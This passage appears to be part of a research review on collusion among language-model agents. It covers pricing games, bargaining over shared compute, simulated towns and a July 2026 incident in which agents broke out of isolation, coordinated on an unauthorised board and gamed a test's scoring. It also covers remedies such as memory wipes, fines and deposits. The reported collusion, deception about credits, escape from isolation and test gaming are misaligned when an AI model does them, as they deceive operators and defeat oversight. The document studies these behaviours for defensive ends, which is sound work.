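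Lin and colleagues think the agents stayed out because they anticipated retaliation. The agents' behaviour also fits a simpler explanation, that each agent kept recommending in its notes the market that had already been profitable. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by forcing one agent to re-enter and watching how the other responds.

### How fragile is the collusion?

These early experiments used identical agents, whereas real competitors may differ in their goals, data and software. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences with agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. The researchers set an agent's patience by instructing it to use a discount factor of 0.95 or 0.

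| Two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| Both impatient | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other doesn't | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simple learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One patient agent, one simple learning program that no longer adapts | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

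Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as the theory predicts, but didn't remove all of the price increase. Under the strict condition, one impatient seller should be enough to end collusion. Part of the remaining 10% may not be collusion, because even a seller that considers only today's profit can charge more when its rival's price is high.

A difference in model size had little effect on the final price. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed, but they took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two identical agents.

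Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, but this result depends on the benchmark. They compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price should fall as sellers are added, and Lee gives it as 1.33 for four sellers in a market with the same settings. The last column below uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

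| Patient sellers | Average price | Above 1.47, as reported | Above the competitive price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

By this measure, four sellers raised prices about as much as two did. Coordination became harder with more sellers, since four took 542 rounds to settle and five did not settle within 1,000. But customers of the five sellers still paid well above the competitive price. The figure for five sellers is the lowest price any of them charged in the final period, so their average price was higher.

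Lee tested whether collusion persists when sellers use models from different companies. He put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. He tried 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. He measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured.

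When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of this gap, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove away too many customers, not because they were competing.

Mixing models in a market didn't reduce collusion on average. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the models they combined, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to open with the highest price, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets because they priced a few cents below it. A regulator who punished only the seller that first raised its price would therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

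Together, these experiments suggest that collusion between language-model agents depends on the agents' goals and what they can see, and that using models of different brands or sizes does little to protect customers. Both studies used small or cheap models in simulated markets where only prices changed, so their percentages don't predict outcomes in real markets. Evidence from real prices concerns older pricing software. Lee cites work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did.

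### Bargaining over a shared machine

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to negotiate while doing other work, unlike agents in a pricing game, which only set prices. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a different program, usually within 25 minutes, and shared one machine for running code. They bid for time on it from a budget of 1,000 credits, could send private messages, and then voted on the order. After finishing one program, they moved on to another, up to a total of four. The researchers tested eight models and analysed more than 1,500 records of individual agents' work.

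The instructions made bids the main basis for allocating time, but some agents added rules of their own. One proposed breaking ties by task number, an arbitrary rule that everyone could apply without discussion. Another agent later cited this rule as established practice. Agents also promised to take turns, gave up good slots to build goodwill and kept promises that had become disadvantageous. One explained that a commitment has to hold even when keeping it means giving something up.

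Memory made the difference in the comparison that Kumar and colleagues ran with one model, GLM-5.3. The figures are shares of negotiation rounds.

| Behaviour | With memory across rounds | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Returning or promising favours | 18% | 0% |
| Forming a coalition | 27% | 0% |
| Staying loyal to a coalition | 6% | 0% |
| Protecting a reputation | 6% | 0% |

Some of these zeros are almost inevitable, since an agent can't honour a promise it has no record of. The zero for forming coalitions is more informative, because an agent without memory could still propose a coalition. That result fits the theory, in which a promise has value only if later rounds depend on it.

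Whether agents built relationships of this kind also depended on the model. Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 all did, while Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 built none and gpt-oss-120b hardly any. The second group mostly used ordinary scheduling rules, such as letting the shortest job go first. Small differences between models may not be real, because other language models classified the negotiations, using categories that a language model proposed and the researchers revised.

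Some coalitions shut other agents out. Kumar and colleagues describe a standing agreement to take turns and compare it to bid rotation, in which companies secretly agree whose turn it is to win a contract. The comparison is apt, but they haven't shown whether these arrangements made the group's work better or worse. Taking turns may just have saved the agents time they would have spent bidding.

Some of the arrangements also gave way to bidding wars late in a run. The study's design may partly explain this, because after every task each agent wrote a report that encouraged it to drop strategies that hadn't worked. By contrast, the pairs of agents that Cahyono studied kept colluding after the reward for it had ended.

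### Telling agents how to regard one another

The agents in SCARCE developed their relationships, but a designer can also assign them. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a few lines to each agent's instructions specifying how favourably it regarded the others, how much it trusted their statements or how it responded to their proposals. Each relation was either positive or negative and stayed fixed.

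The agents then played GovSim, a simulation in which fishers share a lake. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk, and the game ends after 12 months or when the fish run out. Each group had three or five agents, all running the same model (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B). Each setting had five runs.

In groups of three, positive relations led to more sustainable fishing than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The other two comparisons both involved Qwen, and their intervals were too wide to show a direction.

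The benefit of positive relations was much less reliable when compared with saying nothing about relations, which is the comparison a designer would usually make. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to like or trust one another barely changed their results in groups of five. Llama agents often improved substantially, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen agents improved in some settings and got worse in others. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral changed the outcome compared with not mentioning relations.

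When three different models debated factual questions, giving them fully positive relations usually lowered the accuracy of their final answers compared with giving them no relations. In some conditions, the models agreed more often but were right less often when they agreed.

### Five worlds of ten agents

The longest of these simulations gave agents much more freedom. For *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns, each with ten agents, for 15 days. The agents had persistent memory, more than 120 tools, and a town hall where they could vote on new rules and on how to share resources. An agent that ran out of energy died. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the software let agents commit them. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

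| Model | Alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Regular voting, but crimes kept rising throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; every agent dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no votes and little cooperation |
| All four | 3 | The most votes, little agreement; crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

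The Claude town looks like the clearest success at coordination, but its near-unanimous votes can also mean that agents approve whatever comes up. It also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none when records showed it had some. The town's habit of helping members in need may have made such requests worth trying.

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. For Claude agents, the share rose slightly, from zero in their own town to 0.04% in the mixed one.

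This is weak evidence that agents adopt one another's norms. The increase for Claude consists of three actions by one agent. The drop for Grok is large, but it compares a town that collapsed in four days to three agents in one that lasted much longer. Crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because most of its agents had died. The researchers ran each town several times and report consistent general outcomes, but they give detailed figures for only one run of each. They also chose cheaper models and say the results shouldn't be used to rank models.

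The towns diverged within the first week, so an operator might be able to detect trouble early. Another paper, *Agent Drift* (2026), describes how groups of agents deteriorate over long runs. Its main loss figures are projections from simulations, not measurements of working systems, so they need careful reading.

### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case outside such experiments happened during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what they did in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three investigators, one from the research group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

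About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored their work, not to steal the answers.

The coordination grew in stages. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. The board let agents build on what others had already tried.

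Agents also developed conventions. Kumar and colleagues describe agents that marked shared items with words such as HOLD and VETO and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments. These words seem to have created simple temporary roles, in which one agent could claim an item and others could object. The agents in SCARCE used similar methods to decide whose turn it was.

The repeated-game condition probably explains little of this. It applies when each agent could gain by not cooperating, but these agents all faced the same test, and one agent's discovery did not make the others worse off. Their situation was closer to the naming game, where the main difficulty is agreeing on a convention. Once the board existed, an agent could save effort by using what was there, and each contribution made the board more useful to the next agent.

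About 500 of the agents that used the board never joined the attack, so using it didn't commit an agent to taking part. Comparing what those agents had read with what the other 700 had read could help explain why some joined and others didn't. An investigation after the fact can't show what would have happened without the board, or whether a smaller group would have organised itself in the same way.

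## Once agents have settled into a harmful pattern, what ends it?

An operator who finds two agents colluding could stop rewarding them for it, penalise it, replace one of them or erase their memory. Cahyono tested all four responses on pairs that were already colluding, as well as repairing the fault that had led them to collude. Other researchers have studied limits that apply from the start, such as fines, deposits and a participant that refuses to join in.

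### Resuming the same history with one change

Cahyono used a task designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In each episode, two agents each check a different piece of Python code for bugs. They send each other two messages of up to 200 characters, then each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule lets an agent accept work only on the basis of the other's complete log. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, too long to fit in the messages, so an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting everything, including sound work.

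An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other agent's work was correct, and another 10 if the other agent judges its work correctly. Accepting therefore usually earns more than rejecting. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding once both agents had accepted in two episodes. On average, this took about six episodes with GPT-6-Luna, three with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and seven with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

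At that point Cahyono saved the pair's full history. Cahyono saved 15 histories per model, 45 in all, and resumed each one many times, changing one thing each time. All versions of a history start from the same past, so differences between them come from the change or from chance, not from how the collusion began. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards, usually over five episodes. Cahyono deleted memories as the reward stopped.

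| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, explained | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
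| Reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| All memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Why ending the reward changed so little

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. Even GPT-6-Luna, whose collusion rate fell to 56%, colluded less in only 8 of its 15 histories, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

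Earlier feedback probably explains much of this. When two fresh agents obeyed the rule and rejected sound work, they earned nothing and received a review saying they had "reached the wrong verdict". The later notice ended the points but didn't retract that feedback. It also said that the verification protocol was unchanged. A pair that was used to accepting summaries could have read that as permission to continue.

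A pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories supports this explanation. When agents could remember only their last five episodes, they colluded in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five, when no rewarded episodes remained in memory. With full memory, they colluded in 72% of episodes throughout. The lock-in lasted only as long as the agents had a record of the rewarded episodes, much as Chen found with possessive assistants.

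The penalty was too small to be a good test of whether punishment works. An agent that accepted sound work gained 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 10 for breaking the rule, so it ended up with the same score as if it had rejected the work. A larger penalty might have worked better. Explaining the penalty had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna and a small one on DeepSeek, while Gemini's decline was not statistically significant.

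### Replacing one of the colluders

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory and leaving its partner's intact.

| After one agent was replaced | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward off: remaining colluder accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward off: newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward on: collusion returns within five episodes | 50% | 100% | 87% |
| Reward on, both agents replaced: collusion returns | 13% | 100% | 27% |

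Once the reward stopped, the pair no longer colluded, because collusion required both agents and the newcomer always refused. But the agent that had colluded before kept accepting unverified work. It may have had no information that its new partner was refusing, since the reviews that reported verdicts had stopped along with the reward. Telling GPT-6-Luna's colluders that they had a new partner with no memory of the past made no difference.

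This suggests that the colluder had come to treat a summary from anyone as sufficient evidence, rather than keeping a bargain with a particular partner. However, Cahyono cites work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which simple learning programs that set prices stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each had adapted to the one it trained with.

With the reward on, newcomers also began by rejecting, but they learned to accept because of the points they earned. With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, collusion returned faster when one colluder remained than in a fresh pair, since only one agent had to learn. Fresh DeepSeek pairs colluded so quickly that keeping a colluder couldn't speed them up.

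Collusion still returned within five episodes in 69 of the 90 runs where the replacement was a different model. It returned least often between GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, in 13 of 30 runs.

### What a memory wipe can and can't do

Deleting both agents' memories ended collusion in every history, but the reward for colluding had also stopped. When the reward continued, all 15 DeepSeek pairs were colluding again within five episodes of a full wipe, so the same incentive can bring collusion back after memories are deleted.

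A wipe also helps only if fresh agents behave well. In Cahyono's main task they do, because they reject unverified work. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna agents as competing sellers, fresh agents opened with prices above the monopoly level, so replacing colluding agents raised the price above the collusive one.

Agents can also recover a pattern from records outside their own memory. In another pilot, sellers in an auction lost their memories and chat, but they read the public record of trades and kept asking the same price. Most of those prices weren't far from competitive, so this doesn't show that collusion can survive a wipe. But an operator could overlook such records. After an incident like the one at OpenAI in July, wiping the agents' memories would achieve little if their message board stayed up.

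A full wipe of the agents' memory also erases everything else they have learned. A coding agent may know which tests give false alarms and which repairs have already failed, and a fresh agent would have to relearn this. Agents that share a machine would forget whose turn it was and what they had promised one another. Investigators would lose evidence unless the operator first saved a copy.

Deleting only part of the memory would save some of this knowledge, but Cahyono found no part whose deletion stopped collusion in every model. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding without its past messages, while DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part it lost. For Gemini, the effect depended on how the collusion had begun. After losing their messages, the five pairs that had explicitly agreed to accept each other's work still colluded in 96% of episodes, compared with 22% for the other ten. The agreement had probably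 left traces elsewhere in memory, such as in the reasons agents gave for their verdicts.

An operator could instead archive the old record and give fresh agents a short list of checked facts. Cahyono's agents remembered full transcripts, so nobody knows whether this would keep the collusion out. A summary might omit the collusion or condense it into an instruction.

### Repairing the cause

In the last test, Cahyono lifted the message limit, told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it. This change took effect at once, and it didn't require a monitor to catch anyone or the agents' memories to be wiped.

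This is the study's most promising result, but it is less conclusive than it looks. Cahyono didn't give colluders the same faulty work under the old message limit, so we don't know how much of it they would have accepted before the repair. They might have rejected most of it, since in a separate pilot GPT-6-Luna colluders accepted work in only 2 of 27 cases when their partner admitted it might be wrong. The test shows that colluders used complete logs to catch errors once they could get them, but not whether they would have insisted on a log when the work was sound.

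In this task the cause was known from the start, but operators will often find it harder to identify. Removing it may also be expensive. Agents that read a 24,000-character log in every episode take longer and cost more to run, which may be why someone set a message limit. Allowing summaries would be cheaper and would end the rule-breaking, but the work would be checked just as poorly.

### Was it collusion?

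Accepting summaries technically counts as collusion, since both agents broke the rule and gained points. But the operator had also set up the points and reviews, which favoured accepting. An employee whose manager demands a form that doesn't exist, and complains whenever work stops for lack of it, would probably start working without the form.

The agents' other behaviour fits this more innocent reading. In a pilot with ten GPT-6-Luna histories, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and an honest "no" took 10 points from its partner. Colluders accepted their partner's work in 50 of 60 cases, but told the auditor the truth in all 60. When Cahyono introduced a new rule they could satisfy, they followed it. Breaking one unworkable rule hadn't made them generally dishonest or loyal to each other.

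However, four DeepSeek pairs and five Gemini pairs openly agreed to accept each other's work. Both models also mostly continued after a message told them that accepting work without the log broke the rule, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Cahyono considers the start of the behaviour a reasonable adaptation and its persistence the problem. That seems right, although the persistence is less surprising because nobody had corrected the original feedback.

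What the behavior is called matters less to operators than its effect. If they rely on agents to check complete logs, they aren't getting those checks, whatever the agents' reasons.

The unworkable rule also limits how far the results apply. Agents that had found a profitable way to cheat under a sensible rule might give it up more readily or hide it better. Cahyono's evidence comes from one artificial game, and the results partly changed on a second kind of task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, they still colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped silently, but in only 1 of 25 after Cahyono told them it had stopped.

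Cahyono also kept only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to collude might have been easier to stop. With 15 histories per model, the study could detect large or consistent changes but may have missed weaker ones. The study has a single author, who used an AI coding assistant to write the analysis code and draft the text. The code and records are public, but the results still need independent replication.

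### Enforced rules and written ones

Fines can work when they exceed what collusion earns. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested fines in the two-good market that Lin and colleagues' sellers had divided between them, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in identical and mixed pairs.

The experiment had three conditions, with 90 runs each. In one, the sellers had no rules about collusion. In another, their instructions banned colluding and dividing the market. In the third, a program checked public market data every round and gave suspicious sellers a warning, then fines, then suspension. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and sellers could regain good standing by competing again. All sellers could see each other's status.

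| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban had almost no effect on average, and GPT-5 Mini pairs colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

The condition for deterrence is

p · S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. With the profits given earlier for this market, Δπ is 1,800 − 1,444, or 356 per round. If we treat each round separately, a 35% fine takes 630 and deters collusion only if the program catches at least 57% of it. A 75% fine needs to catch 26%, and a 100% fine 20%. By the same formula, Cahyono's penalty only broke even, with p = 1 and both S and Δπ equal to 10.

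Fines may not account for all of the improvement. Sellers under enforcement also received an update on their status every round and advice to diversify across both goods, while the written ban never changed. The program monitored the same signs of market division that the researchers used to score collusion, so sellers could have learned to stay below its thresholds while colluding in some other way, without the scores revealing it.

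Enforcement also required frequent intervention. It produced 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction. Sellers' total profits were 16% lower than without rules, partly because of the fines. Someone also has to choose the thresholds and accept that they will sometimes punish honest sellers. The rules applied from the first round, so the experiment shows that enforcement can keep collusion from taking hold, but not that it would break up a pair that had already settled into it.

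### Deposits and rewards for reporting

Market data can reveal a divided market, but some collusion is harder to detect from outside, so *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying colluders to inform on one another. Every agent puts down a deposit when it joins. A colluder that reports a plan before it does damage receives the other colluders' deposits, and cryptography hides who made the report. The reporter must also put down a separate deposit, which it loses if the accused agents don't behave as the report predicted.

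With n colluders and a deposit of D, a reporter receives (n − 1) · D. This has to be at least as much as it would earn by colluding. In the worst case, the colluders share all M tasks among themselves, each worth a profit of u, so

D ≥ M · u / (n · (n − 1))

With 100 tasks worth 10 each, two colluders could earn 500 apiece, so the deposit one collects by reporting the other must be at least 500. With five colluders, each earns only 200 and a reporter collects four deposits, so a deposit of 50 is enough. Larger conspiracies are easier to break because each member has more to gain by betraying the rest.

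Liu and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. With no deposit, every agent colluded. At the models' least random setting, a deposit of 1,000 ended collusion with Gemini, while ending it with DeepSeek took 2,000. At a more random setting, it took 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero with all three models. Both the reward and the anonymity mattered. With a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63% to 85% when reporters lost their anonymity.

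Deposits tie up money that honest agents could use. Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least 2,000, more than a quarter of what an honest agent earned over their whole simulation. Their worst-case formula could require as much as 50,000 for the simulation's 1,000 tasks at 100 each, so the recommended deposit works only if colluders can't capture most of the work.

The method also needs an honest manager who can verify reports, and agents that respond to money as the theory assumes. It is best suited to explicit plots, which give agents something to report. In one demonstration, a robot arm offered a robot car a share of the profits for blocking a rival arm, and the car could have reported that offer. Two sellers that gradually settle into separate markets without communicating have no plan to report. Cahyono's GPT-6-Luna agents would have needed little or no reward, since they admitted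 what they had done when an auditor asked.

### One seller that won't play along

Adding or converting a single participant can sometimes break collusion without any monitoring. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) prove this in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* for a simple market where the cheapest seller gets every sale. Prices run from 0, the competitive level, to 1. All sellers use AI agents that keep the price high, until one switches to a no-regret strategy, which earns, on average over many rounds, about as much as the best fixed price would have earned against the same rivals. The paper uses this strategy to model a person who sets prices by hand.

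If the seller that switches was earning no more than the median, the price falls to the order of (1 + ln N)/N. If any M sellers switch, it falls to at most about M/e^(M−1).

| Sellers in the market (one switches) | Price | Sellers that switch | Highest possible price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.09 |

In a large market, a typical seller earns only a small share of the collusive profit. Because the arrangement was stable, the seller can't earn noticeably more by switching to a no-regret strategy. But if prices stayed high after the switch, it would undercut them and earn much more, so prices must fall. With only two sellers, each already earns a large share, so the price can stay high.

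Few sellers would adopt this strategy voluntarily, because a seller that switches gives up a stable arrangement for no gain, and customers get the benefit. A regulator would have to require the strategy or pay sellers to use it. Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators check sellers with lower profits as well as the most profitable ones, because prices can stay close to 1 when the top earner is the one that switches.

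The guarantee for a single switch also no longer holds if the other agents notice the switch and adjust their arrangement around that seller. The price can then return to almost 1 in a market of any size. Language-model agents that rewrite their plans every round may well be able to adapt in this way, but Collina and colleagues' results are purely mathematical, and nobody has tested them on agents that were already colluding.
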